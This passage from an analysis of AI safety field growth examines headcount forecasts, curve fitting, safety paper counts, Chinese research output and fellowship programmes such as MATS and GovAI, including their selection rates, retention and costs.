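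In 2022 McAleese expected the number of technical organisations to double from 20 to 40 by about 2029. His 2025 list has 67 active ones, but 39 of them date from 2022 or earlier, so it covers a broader set than the original 20 and can't be used to judge the forecast. A fair test would need a new 2025 estimate for the original 20 plus any organisations founded since. He also forecast 1,000 technical researchers by 2028, which is still possible but would require growth of about 18% a year from 604.

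Kidd wants the field to grow by a factor of 10 to 100 within eight years, which requires annual growth of 33% to 78%. The field would grow 3.5-fold in that time at 17% a year, 6-fold at 25% and almost 15-fold at 40%.

### Which curve fits

McAleese fitted curves to the technical and non-technical data separately. An exponential fitted the technical FTEs best, and a straight line fitted the non-technical FTEs well, although their growth seemed to speed up around 2023.

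He then described the line as growth of about 30% a year, but a line's percentage growth falls every year, so the rate can't be constant. The figure probably comes from the endpoints, since going from 10 non-technical FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025 averages 30% a year. The 10 people in 2010 are Google DeepMind's current governance staff, counted as if they had all been there since the company was founded that year. From 2016, when the series reaches 84, the average is 22%.

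A straight line fitted to the whole non-technical series rises by about 33 people a year, or 7% of the 2025 total, and gives about minus 70 people for 2010. It fits the middle of the period reasonably well but is a poor basis for forecasting, since organisations founded in 2023 and 2024 account for 88 and 96 FTEs respectively.

One reader thought the exponential was wrong for the technical data as well, because the 2025 points made the curves for organisations and FTEs look more like S-curves. That would mean growth was already slowing towards a ceiling. McAleese replied that the curves probably flattened because it was only September and his data didn't yet include everything that would be founded in 2025.

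His list by founding year shows where the flattening comes from:

| Year founded | Technical FTEs in 2025 | Non-technical FTEs in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 110 | 26 |
| 2022 | 117 | 41 |
| 2023 | 136 | 88 |
| 2024 | 83 | 96 |
| 2025 (to September) | 24 | 11 |

McAleese's reply explains only part of this. The technical figure had already dropped in 2024, which was a complete year. The non-technical figure did not drop in 2024, but the European AI Office makes up 50 of the 96.

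Back-projection is a better answer to the reader than the one McAleese gave. An organisation founded in 2021 has had four years to hire, while one founded in 2024 has had about one. If McAleese had used his 2025 method in 2022, he would have added 4 people to that year for Epoch AI. Using it in 2025, he added 25. New organisations are also harder to find. The last couple of years in a series made this way will therefore nearly always look flat, even if growth is steady, and will look steeper when someone repeats the exercise later.

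The flattening is therefore weak evidence for a ceiling. The steep rise from 2020 to 2023 also comes from founding dates, which weakens the case for exponential growth. For example, the series adds 40 people for Anthropic in 2021 and none afterwards.

### Why two counts can't settle it

The 16 annual points on McAleese's graph come from a single count, made in 2025, and a list of founding dates. His 2022 count is the only other one made by a similar method. A line and an exponential each have two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a rate, so both can fit any two counts exactly. A logistic curve also has an adjustable ceiling, and it can fit both counts exactly with any ceiling above the later one.

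More counts would help only if they were far enough apart in time for the curves to differ by more than the errors in the data. Logistic growth is close to exponential while a population is well below its ceiling, and exponential growth is close to linear at first, according to *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), which works through all three models.

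A ceiling is especially hard to see in advance. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explained why, using the equation for logistic growth:

growth per year = k × (1 − y/L) × y

Here y is the current size, L the ceiling and k the early growth rate. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth depends almost entirely on k. We can therefore estimate k quite well from early data, but those data contain very little information about L. We can start to estimate L around the turning point, where growth is fastest.

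Even perfect data might not show where growth will level off. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then slow down. On such a curve, no measurement taken below 1,000 could distinguish a ceiling of 2,000 from one of 5,000. Nobody knows whether AI safety's growth would slow gradually or stop suddenly, for example because funding stopped rising.

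People who fit S-curves too early tend to place the turning point close to the date of the forecast. Sandberg and colleagues found this repeatedly when they fitted curves to a simulated epidemic before its turning point. Predictions of peak oil have gone wrong in a similar way. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, and people have kept predicting an imminent peak while production has continued to rise.

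Fitted S-curves usually put the ceiling too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. It recommends trying several fits and favouring the one with the highest ceiling. McAleese's data are noisy enough that a low ceiling fitted to them would deserve little trust.

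The exponential's better fit isn't strong evidence either. Sandberg and colleagues quote the forecasters Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, who simulated data from known growth processes in 1998 and found that how well a curve fit the data was a poor guide to which process had produced it.

Sandberg and colleagues point out that the first people to adopt a technology may differ from the majority who come later, in which case early data contain no information about the majority. Better curve-fitting can't solve this problem, which could also affect forecasts for AI safety. Many early researchers came from effective altruism and related communities and joined because they already worried about existential risk. How fast they joined may be a poor guide to how fast ordinary machine learning researchers will switch to safety work, or how many ever will.

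The available figures make linear growth throughout 2017 to 2025 unlikely, because yearly additions increased after 2022 instead of staying constant. McAleese's counts imply that the field, starting with a few dozen people in 2017, added around 70 people a year up to 2022 and 233 a year after that. The back-projected totals rise by 91 and then 138 a year over the same two periods.

The percentage rates fell, however, from around 60% to 40% using the counts and from 25% to 17% using back-projection. A logistic curve has rising additions and a falling percentage rate in its lower half, but poor data could produce the same pattern. A tiny starting figure for 2017 exaggerates the early rate in the counts, and missing hires at young organisations lower the later rate in the back-projection. Joining Todd's two estimates to McAleese's two technical counts gives growth of 27% a year up to 2022 and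 26% afterwards, which is almost exactly exponential, but Todd's figures are too rough for that agreement to mean much.

### Projections from 1,100 people

The following curves are illustrations, not forecasts. They all pass within a few people of McAleese's totals of 400 in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. The exponential curve grows by 40% a year, and the linear one adds 233 people a year. The two logistic curves have ceilings of 2,000 and 5,000 people, with growth parameters (r) of 0.53 and 0.39 per year, respectively.

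| Year | Exponential | Linear | Logistic, ceiling 2,000 | Logistic, ceiling 5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1,540 | 1,333 | 1,349 | 1,473 |
| 2027 | 2,156 | 1,567 | 1,558 | 1,910 |
| 2028 | 3,018 | 1,800 | 1,713 | 2,389 |
| 2029 | 4,226 | 2,033 | 1,820 | 2,876 |

From 2026 to 2028, the line and the lower logistic curve stay within 90 people of each other, so no count could show whether the field is growing without limit or approaching a maximum size. The exponential and the line differ by about 200 people in 2026, which is less than the almost 270 people added by using Olson's figure for staff at four AI companies instead of McAleese's.

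By 2028 the exponential projection is about 1,200 people above the linear one, and a count using McAleese's 2025 list and rules should detect that gap. Anyone doing the count would need to keep the old organisations separate from newly discovered ones and estimate past staff for the new ones, ideally from archived staff pages. Otherwise better searching would look like exponential growth again. The 80,000 Hours estimate of a "few thousand" people for 2026 can't serve as a third data point because it uses a much broader definition. Comparing it with the 1,100 would suggest that the field had roughly tripled in a year.

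### What an extra year adds

Suppose the most dangerous AI systems would arrive at the end of 2028, and a slowdown delays them until the end of 2029. Safety researchers then have four years from the start of 2026 instead of three. Treating each year's headcount as that year's person-years of work gives these totals:

| Curve | Person-years, 2026–2028 | Person-years, 2029 | Increase from the extra year |
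| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 6,714 | 4,226 | 63% |
| Linear | 4,700 | 2,033 | 43% |
| Logistic, ceiling 2,000 | 4,620 | 1,820 | 39% |
| Logistic, ceiling 5,000 | 5,771 | 2,876 | 50% |

Even if the field stopped growing, a fourth year would let it do 33% more work. Growth adds between 6 percentage points, on the lower logistic curve, and 30, on the exponential. Raising the lower logistic curve's steepness, r, to 0.75 changes the total increase in work by less than one percentage point, although the curve then no longer passes through the 2022 count.

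These percentages leave out research from before 2026, much of which will still be useful. The back-projected series adds up to about 6,200 person-years from 2010 to 2025, which is probably too high because the early figures are too high. If those person-years are included, the extra year adds 33% to all the work ever done if growth is exponential, 19% if it is linear and 17% on the lower logistic curve.

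Faster growth could substitute for extra time. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares two futures for a field that has been growing by 20% a year. If that rate continues for five years, both the number of people and the total work ever done rise to about 2.5 times their present level. If growth jumps to 50% a year, the number of people rises to about 7.6 times its present level, but total work only to four times, because most of the new researchers arrive near the end. At 20% growth, the field would take about seven and a half years to reach the same total, so raising growth to 50% for five years is worth about two and a half extra years.

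*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* then estimates how close alignment would be to solved in each case, but this relies on its author's gut feeling that the work is 10 to 20% done. The comparison of person-years is more reliable, though it depends on the field's past growth rate. If the field has always grown by 20% a year, its total work so far equals about five and a half years of work at its current size, and five years of 50% growth would multiply that total by about 4. If it has always grown by 40% a year, the total equals only about three years of work at its current size, and the same five years of growth would multiply it by about 6.5.

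## Papers, author profiles and the growth of AI research as a whole

McAleese could count only people at organisations he had found. Published papers are a useful check on his figures, because anyone can search a conference's proceedings without first knowing who employs the authors. The number of safety papers has grown much faster than his headcounts, and most of the growth comes from researchers outside the specialist organisations.

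### How many papers are about safety

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva aimed to show how rarely safety research deals with racism, but the counts are also the best recent evidence on the amount of safety research.

Silva counted a paper as safety research if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, keeping doubtful cases as candidates. A second model then assessed how central safety was to each of the 3,172 candidates and removed those that mentioned it only in passing, leaving 2,182 papers.

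| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The number of safety papers grew by 107% a year, compared with 24% for all papers. There were 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 combined, so the yearly number rose at least tenfold between 2022 and 2025. McAleese's technical headcount doubled over the same three years.

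The classification seems reliable enough to support a trend this large. Silva repeated the first stage on a sample of papers with another developer's model, and the two models' results on which papers to keep matched 98% of the time. The second stage is weaker. Its results matched 85% of the time, and much of that could be chance because most candidates pass. But the share of papers that passed the first stage rose in the same way as the final share.

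Part of the rise comes from how Silva defined safety research. Silva counted research on attacking or defending large language models as safety, but the same kind of research on narrow vision models as reliability. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would therefore enter the safety count while in the same job and using similar methods. Red-teaming is the second largest safety topic, with 422 papers, after interpretability, with 761. Silva included interpretability work on toy models if it gave general insight into how models represent things or reason.

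Broader definitions give far more papers and, in some places, much slower growth. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. Between 2019 and 2024, US output grew by 66%, or 11% a year, and Chinese output grew by 365%, or 36% a year.

Safety's share of AI research depends on which papers are counted in the total. ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which used data up to 2022, defined safety broadly but put its share at only 2% because the total included AI research of every kind. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also defined safety broadly but covered only generative AI papers from five large companies and six leading US universities. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers, or 12.5%, as safety and reliability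 research.

Even two studies of mostly the same conferences can disagree about which papers are about safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* selected papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Silva found 1,882 of its safety papers in the newer dataset, but had classed only 27% of them as safety and most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

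### From papers to people

More papers could mean more researchers, or the same researchers writing more, perhaps with AI tools. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, separated the two for computer science as a whole. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so that a paper with four authors gives each of them a quarter. On that basis:

papers = number of authors × average papers per author

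Between 2022 and 2025, growth in the number of authors accounted for 98.9% of the growth in preprints, and higher output per author accounted for the other 1.1%. When Li and colleagues credited each preprint only to its first author, growth in the number of authors still accounted for 91%.

This makes it unlikely that AI-assisted writing explains the tenfold rise in safety papers, unless safety researchers are very different from other computer scientists. People who published in both 2021 and 2025 did increase their output by 41%, but the average stayed stable because many newcomers wrote less.

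Not every author is a full-time researcher. Li and colleagues found that 56% of the people who posted a computer science preprint in 2021 posted none in 2025, and that two-thirds of the 2025 authors had entered since 2021. Safety research also has many one-time authors. *Mind the Gap!* found 9,634 people whose papers in its dataset were purely about safety, but only 1,233 of them had written two or more in about five years. Another 2,328 people with at least two papers had a mixture of safety and ethics work. The count of 1,233 is about twice McAleese's technical headcount. It uses a broader definition and does not include the 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences.

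NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had 25,677 authors in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. If 6.4% of them worked on safety papers, in line with Silva's share across all ten conferences, that would be about 1,600 people. McAleese's list has 604 technical FTEs worldwide. The two figures are compatible if most of the 1,600 spend only part of their time on safety, such as professors with several projects or students helping on one paper.

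Most of these people probably don't work for the organisations on lists like McAleese's. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that the number of safety papers at NeurIPS and two similar conferences rose from 9 in 2019 to 954 in 2026, and that their share of all papers increased more than 25-fold. Specialist safety organisations or funders were behind 5 of the safety papers in 2019 and 150 in 2026. The number with no such connection rose from 4 to 804.

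This supports the complaint that McAleese counted people at AI safety organisations rather than everyone doing AI safety research. It also suggests that the group he missed is growing faster than the one he counted. If so, his growth rate is too low for technical research as a whole, by an amount that depends on how many hours these authors spend on safety, which the papers don't record.

Paper counts, by contrast, miss some of the specialists' work. Silva found only 28 papers in six years that were mainly about control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. McAleese's list has 110 FTEs at organisations he classed under evaluations or control. These groups publish much of their work as preprints, reports and blog posts, which Silva left out. Companies also do research that outsiders cannot count, and Strauss and colleagues point to evidence that they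 are keeping more of their findings internal.

### Google Scholar profiles

McAleese used a different check for governance, counting the people who listed "AI governance" as an interest on their Google Scholar profiles. He found 45 in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. That is growth of about 88% a year, faster than the 71% a year implied by his non-technical headcounts.

The profiles are evidence of interest in the subject, but they're a poor measure of the workforce. Adding a label takes a few seconds, and an established law professor might add one after "AI governance" became a common term. Others may use the term for how a company manages its own software, which has little to do with severe risks. People who leave the field often keep their profiles, so the number can rise even when the workforce doesn't. Many advocates and policy staff never publish academic work and have no profile.

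### Chinese safety papers

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, tracks research that McAleese's list largely misses. In its July 2026 report, it counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

Concordia explained its method in an earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It collected preprints and papers to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, and kept only those about frontier models, meaning mainly large general-purpose models and models for scientific research. It found an average of 6 papers a month from April to October 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year. If the method hasn't changed, output almost quadrupled between early 2024 and April 2026, growing by over 80% a year.

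The latest rise, from 36 to 57, is much less certain. If those are totals for single months, random variation alone means the underlying increase could be anywhere from about 4% to 140%. Conference deadlines can also push many papers into the same month.

Concordia also counts research groups, which is closer to counting people. In 2024, a group qualified if at least one of its researchers was among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on three or more of these papers. Eleven groups qualified that year, and the 2026 report has 28, of which 20 are at universities. Changes in this count can mislead. It fell from 13 to 11 in 2024 because Concordia had raised its standard, even though more groups had become interested in safety.

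Converting the 28 groups into a headcount requires knowing their sizes and how much of their time they spend on safety. But McAleese's technical list contains only one Chinese team, of 10 people, so even if each of the 28 groups had only three or four FTEs on safety, they would add roughly 75 to 100 to his total.

### Safety compared with AI research as a whole

One of McAleese's readers thought that work on AI capabilities was growing by 30 to 40% a year, faster than McAleese's figure of 21% for technical safety. The reader said that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine learning papers had doubled roughly every two years. A tenfold rise over four years is growth of 78% a year, a threefold rise over the same period is 32%, and doubling every two years is 41%.

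The total number of papers in Silva's dataset grew by 33% a year between 2022 and 2025. The number of computer science authors in Li and colleagues' data grew by only 19% a year from 2021 to 2025. However, the number of AI authors has risen by about 9.5% a year relative to computer science overall since the early 2010s. If that trend continued after 2021, the number of AI authors grew by about 30% a year.

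| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) | 2020–2025 | 107% |
| All papers at the same conferences (Silva) | 2020–2025 | 24% |
| All papers at the same conferences (Silva) | 2022–2025 | 33% |
| Computer science preprint authors (Li and colleagues) | 2021–2025 | 19% |
| OpenAI employees | 2021–2025 | 78% |
| Technical safety FTEs (McAleese's two counts) | 2022–2025 | 26% |

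Company headcounts are harder to use. OpenAI's 3,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and support staff, whom it hired in large numbers once it had products to sell. The number of people improving its models has probably grown more slowly than 78% a year, but there is no public count of them.

The reader's comparison is also a little unfair to safety, because the 21% figure goes back to 2010 while the capabilities figures start in 2021. McAleese's two counts imply that the number of specialist safety staff has grown by 26 to 40% a year since 2022. At that rate, it may have grown somewhat more slowly than AI research as a whole or kept pace with it.

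If safety research is growing at 21% a year and AI research at 35%, safety's share of researchers falls by about 10% each year, because 1.21/1.35 ≈ 0.90. For example, if 100 of a field's 5,000 AI researchers work on safety, after five years there would be 259 safety researchers in a field of about 22,400. Safety's share would have dropped from 2% to 1.2%.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, judging by McAleese's figures. He put its technical safety staff at 10 in 2022 and 15 in 2025, while the whole company grew about tenfold from 2021 to 2025.

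Safety's share of papers has moved the other way, but both trends can be real. A university researcher who switches from image classifiers to jailbreaking chatbots raises that share without adding to any safety organisation's staff. A company can also hire hundreds of engineers to build its next model without publishing any more conference papers.

Safety's share of AI papers can rise quickly even as the gap between the number of safety papers and other papers widens. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly number of safety papers in Silva's dataset rose by 1,248, while the number of other papers rose by almost 12,000. This gap matters most for safety work that researchers have to redo for each new kind of model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities. Finding a method that would keep working on later models depends more on how many capable people are looking for one than on their share of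 the field.

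## Fellowships and other training programmes

Machine learning researchers can start working on AI safety by changing the topic of their next paper. People with less research experience, or none in AI, more often enter through a training programme. The usual stages are an introductory course or university group, a technical skills course, a mentored fellowship and a first job, though many people skip at least one. If all fellowships kept as large a share of their graduates in the field as the best-known one reports, the 2026 graduates who stayed would outnumber everyone McAleese counted in 2025. That probably won't happen, for reasons that affect how fast the field can grow.

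### Introductory courses and university groups

Many people start with one of the free online courses from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Participants read for two or three hours, discuss the reading for two hours in a group of about eight with an expert, and repeat this over five days or five weeks. Most begin with a course on AI strategy and then specialise in technical safety, governance or biosecurity.

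BlueDot Impact's *About us* page lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and over 10,000 for 2026. The last figure is a running total, and the others probably are too. If they were yearly figures, the total would have reached 4,800 by the end of 2024. BlueDot still described its total as "over 5,000" after its large 2025 fundraising round, which would mean suspiciously little growth. As running totals, the figures imply about 500 new participants in 2023, 2,600 in 2024 and somewhat over 3,000 a year since.

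A course of this length doesn't qualify anyone for a research job. BlueDot Impact advertises that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but this figure is a poor guide to how many people join AI safety. BlueDot doesn't define the term in the advert, and its graduates include biosecurity students and people who already worked at AI companies or in government. A quarter of 10,000 people would be 2,500, more than twice McAleese's count of the whole field.

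BlueDot also offers Career Transition Grants of $20,000 to $200,000, which let people leave a job and move into the field. It has awarded $12.6 million in grants of all kinds. That total would cover at most 630 career grants, so the number of career changes it has funded is probably much lower.

Students can also join an AI safety group at their university. The nonprofit Kairos funds and mentors the organisers of these groups through its Pathfinder programme, which has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. In autumn 2025 Kairos supported 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries. These figures don't include the students who attend, many of whom may also take a BlueDot course.

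### Skills courses and part-time research

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches programmers the machine learning they need for safety research. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) describes it as a bootcamp in London that lasts four to five weeks. Applicants need to know Python and basic mathematics, and ARENA pays for participants' travel, accommodation and meals. The whole curriculum is also online, so it reaches more people than the bootcamp can take.

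People who want to try research without leaving a job or degree can apply to SPAR, a part-time remote programme that Kairos runs. Each mentor proposes a project and takes on a few mentees, who receive no stipend. In autumn 2025 SPAR had 80 projects and 309 mentees in 55 countries. In spring 2026 it offered over 130 projects, which would mean about 500 mentees if the average number per project stayed the same. Kairos has said it expects to accept well over 500 in a single round. Two rounds of that size would produce 1,000 graduates a year.

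SPAR can grow this fast because an extra mentee costs little. Kairos had only three staff in January 2026 and had deliberately chosen programmes with a low cost per participant. A full-time fellowship must provide housing, a desk and a stipend for each person.

### Full-time fellowships

MATS is the best-known full-time fellowship in technical safety. A fellow works on a research project with a mentor from an organisation such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the UK AI Security Institute, and a research manager helps keep the project on track. Some fellows then get an extension of six months or more. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives that cohort's size as 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the largest so far. The first four cohorts, which ended in summer 2023, averaged about 39 people. From autumn 2026, MATS is running three cohorts a year.

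Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs Astra, a five-month programme for people moving into full-time safety work or founding organisations. At LASR Labs in London, small teams spend 13 weeks taking a project from idea to publication. Pivotal, also in London, is a nine-week fellowship covering technical and governance research. ERA runs a ten-week programme in Cambridge.

AI companies also run their own fellowships. Anthropic's first call for fellows offered 10 to 15 people six months of full-time safety research, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. The programme has since grown. Larkin reports an acceptance rate of about 1.6% from more than 2,000 applications, which implies at least 32 places.

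A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring identified 15 to 20 governance fellowships and guessed that the number of people finishing them each year was in the mid-hundreds. One of the largest is at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where fellows spend three months on a supervised research project. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives 81 fellows for 2025, up 125% on the year before, although the director's introduction gives 74. GovAI planned for around 100 in 2026. Its UK winter cohort had 36 fellows, judging by the *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), about as many as GovAI had in all of 2024.

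| Programme | Format | Published size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BlueDot courses | 25 to 40 hours, online | 10,000 people in total by 2026 |
| SPAR | Part-time, remote | 309 in autumn 2025; well over 500 expected in one 2026 round |
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, full-time | About 39 per cohort to 2023; 120 in summer 2026 |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks, full-time | 15 in 2024; 38 in 2025 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 6 months in the first call | 10 to 15 at first; at least 32 more recently |
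| GovAI fellowships | 3 months, full-time | 36 in 2024; 81 in 2025; about 100 planned for 2026 |

Some newer programmes are for experienced people. The MATS Residency takes up to 30 researchers a year to pursue their own research plans for 6 to 24 months, on salaries of $155,000 to $285,000. In November 2026 Anthropic was advertising a residency for established technical leaders. People on these programmes may well have worked in AI safety already, so they shouldn't all be counted as new entrants.

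### Who gets in

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the selection process for summer 2026 in unusual detail. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest against set criteria, and mentors chose from those who remained.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
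| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 ranked applicants went on a waiting list. About 6.4% of applicants who chose the empirical research track got an offer, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for computing infrastructure. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these groups overlap.

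Many technical fellowships accept under 3% of applicants, according to the spring 2026 review. Pivotal puts its own rate at around 3% and the range for similar programmes at 1 to 5%. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025. If all of them were for its three-month fellowships, it accepted about 0.45%. Part-time remote programmes accept a larger share of applicants, about 20% according to Larkin.

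Fellowships became much harder to get into as the field became better known, but this trend may have stopped. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, 4.3% in summer 2025 and 5.7% in 2026. GovAI's applications nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but its places more than doubled, so its acceptance rate rose slightly.

The application totals exaggerate how many people are trying to enter, because many apply to several programmes. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is one person's record of doing this in a single season. Someone who applies to five fellowships, each with a 5% acceptance rate, has a 23% chance of getting at least one offer if the decisions are independent (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). A typical applicant's chance is lower, because programmes look for similar things and the same strong applicants collect several offers. Still, some of the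 95% rejected by one programme may be accepted by another.

The low acceptance rates are only partly due to a lack of places, since the spring review found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. They may have too few good applicants, or staff may miss good ones because they have little time to read each of several thousand applications.

Several programmes say that applicants need no experience in AI safety. According to informal advice to applicants, however, the typical person accepted to a full-time technical fellowship has already published a first-author paper at a major machine learning conference or done something comparable. Many such people could probably have entered the field without a fellowship.

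### What graduates do next

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have co-founded organisations. The spring review applies the same percentages to those who took part before 2025. Other programmes report retention of 60% to over 80%, but they measure it in different ways:

| Programme | Who the figure covers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 people, 46% of alumni from the first four cohorts | 78% working or interning on alignment, or researching it independently |
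| MATS, spring 2024 extension | Fellows who stayed on after the main programme | 61% full-time in AI safety within five months |
| Astra | First cohort | Over 80% in full-time AI safety roles |
| GovAI | Alumni a year after finishing | About 60% in a longer-term AI governance role |
| Nine fellowships | 647 people with LinkedIn profiles | About 80% in AI safety |

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of the alumni who answered its survey worked on alignment, but more than half didn't answer. The rate for all alumni would be 36% if none of those who didn't answer worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who had left the field had less reason to fill in the survey, so the true rate was probably below 78%.

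A later MATS survey, which 123 alumni answered in the third quarter of 2025, has the same weakness. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact because successful alumni are more likely to respond. The survey's table by cohort also shows 83 to 100% of respondents at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives 50 to 80% or more. In one recent cohort, all 18 respondents are listed as working at a frontier AI company and 94% at an AI safety organisation. Either these categories overlap or someone coded the answers wrongly, so the percentages can't show where people work.

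By December 2024, MATS reported that 33% of the fellows in its extension programme were doing independent research, 22% were studying for a PhD, only 6% worked at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. MATS had chosen to keep funding these fellows after the main programme, so one would expect them to do better than average. However, they had had only five months to find work, and some probably found jobs later.

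Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* is the source of the 80% figure for nine fellowships. Clay searched LinkedIn for alumni of MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal and five others, extracted the data partly with AI tools, and judged by eye, without a formal definition, whether each person worked in AI safety. He called the 80% a rough indication and thought the profiles covered at most about half of all alumni. People who stay in the field have more reason to list a safety fellowship on LinkedIn than people who return to ordinary software jobs. Some of the 647 were also still on a fellowship, which would raise the figure if Clay counted them as working in AI safety.

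In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 30 of the fellows, or 4.5%, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. Some may be building more capable models, which could increase AI risk, but they would still be counted as successes if the measure were how many fellows "work in AI".

GovAI's 60% is probably the best of these figures for judging how many people stay. It refers to a fixed point, a year after the fellowship, and excludes temporary posts. GovAI has also built a database of its alumni's careers, so the figure may depend less on who answers a survey. It slightly understates retention in AI safety as a whole, because some of the other 40% moved from governance to other safety work, and others are still in graduate school.

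None of these figures measures the fellowship's effect. A programme that picks the best 5% of applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. MATS is also well known, which helps its alumni get jobs. In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said that MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, and 24 that it had given them professional connections. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a stronger CV may only help one applicant get a job that another equally good applicant would have taken.

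MATS could better estimate its effect by tracking the applicants on its waiting list. The 63 people on it in summer 2026 had impressed at least one mentor or team, so they were similar to the 126 who received offers. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the waitlisted applicants were working in AI safety two years later, the fellowship would have added roughly 20 people to the field per 100 fellows, not 80. This estimate would still be somewhat too high, since mentors had ranked the fellows above the waitlisted applicants.

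People in the field also disagree about whether recent fellows are stronger than earlier ones. One critic argued in 2025 that the typical MATS fellow had become weaker over several cohorts, and that half could not explain why AI might threaten human existence. MATS replied that technical test scores and mentors' ratings had risen, and that mentors now mostly want people who can run machine learning experiments. Both could be right. Fellows who are strong engineers but care less about catastrophic risk may do good research and still be more likely to leave for a better-paid job elsewhere in AI.

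### What a graduate costs

MATS hasn't published a full cost per graduate, but its offers to applicants give a minimum. Each fellow in summer 2026 received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, a total of $27,000 over 12 weeks. At 80% retention, that is about $34,000 for each graduate who stays in the field. If half of those would have joined anyway, the cost per additional person is about $68,000. These figures exclude housing, meals, travel, research managers and mentors' time, so the full cost is much higher.

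Larkin's support per fellow is also rising, from $2,250 a week in summer 2026 to $3,250 a week for the cohort that starts in January 2027. The new amount consists of a $1,250 stipend and $2,000 for computing, and computing accounts for all of the 44% increase.

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025. This paid for its researchers and a new London office as well as 81 fellows, so the cost per fellow was far below the $147,000 given by dividing the total by 81. Part-time programmes must be much cheaper per person, but a fair comparison would need the cost per graduate who goes on to work in the field.

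### Two thousand graduates and a field of 1,100

The spring 2026 review projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical fellowships during the year, but did not include the calculation. If 80% of 2,000 stayed in the field, it would gain 1,600 people in 12 months. That would more than double the 1,100 FTEs reported in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, even though that total includes governance.

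The headcounts imply far fewer newcomers. McAleese's two counts make annual growth of 25% plausible, which would add 275 people to a field of 1,100. If 10% of the existing workforce also left each year, the field would need about 385 newcomers to grow that much, about a quarter of the 1,600.

The figures for past graduates are similarly mismatched. MATS had trained 446 fellows by the time it advertised the summer 2026 programme. If 80% of them stayed in the field, those 357 people would make up almost a third of the field as McAleese counted it. He found many new organisations, some of them founded by MATS alumni, but a third still seems too high. Either fewer alumni stayed than MATS reports, or many of them work in places that his count missed.

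Some of the gap comes from people who attend more than one programme. In Clay's data, 12.4% of fellows had done another fellowship before and 11.1% did one afterwards. Removing the 12.4% from 2,000 graduates leaves about 1,750 first-timers. The real overlap is probably larger, because people often leave less selective programmes such as SPAR off their LinkedIn profiles. But repeat attendance is very unlikely to explain the whole gap, since it would have to account for about three-quarters of all graduates to bring 1,600 down to 385.

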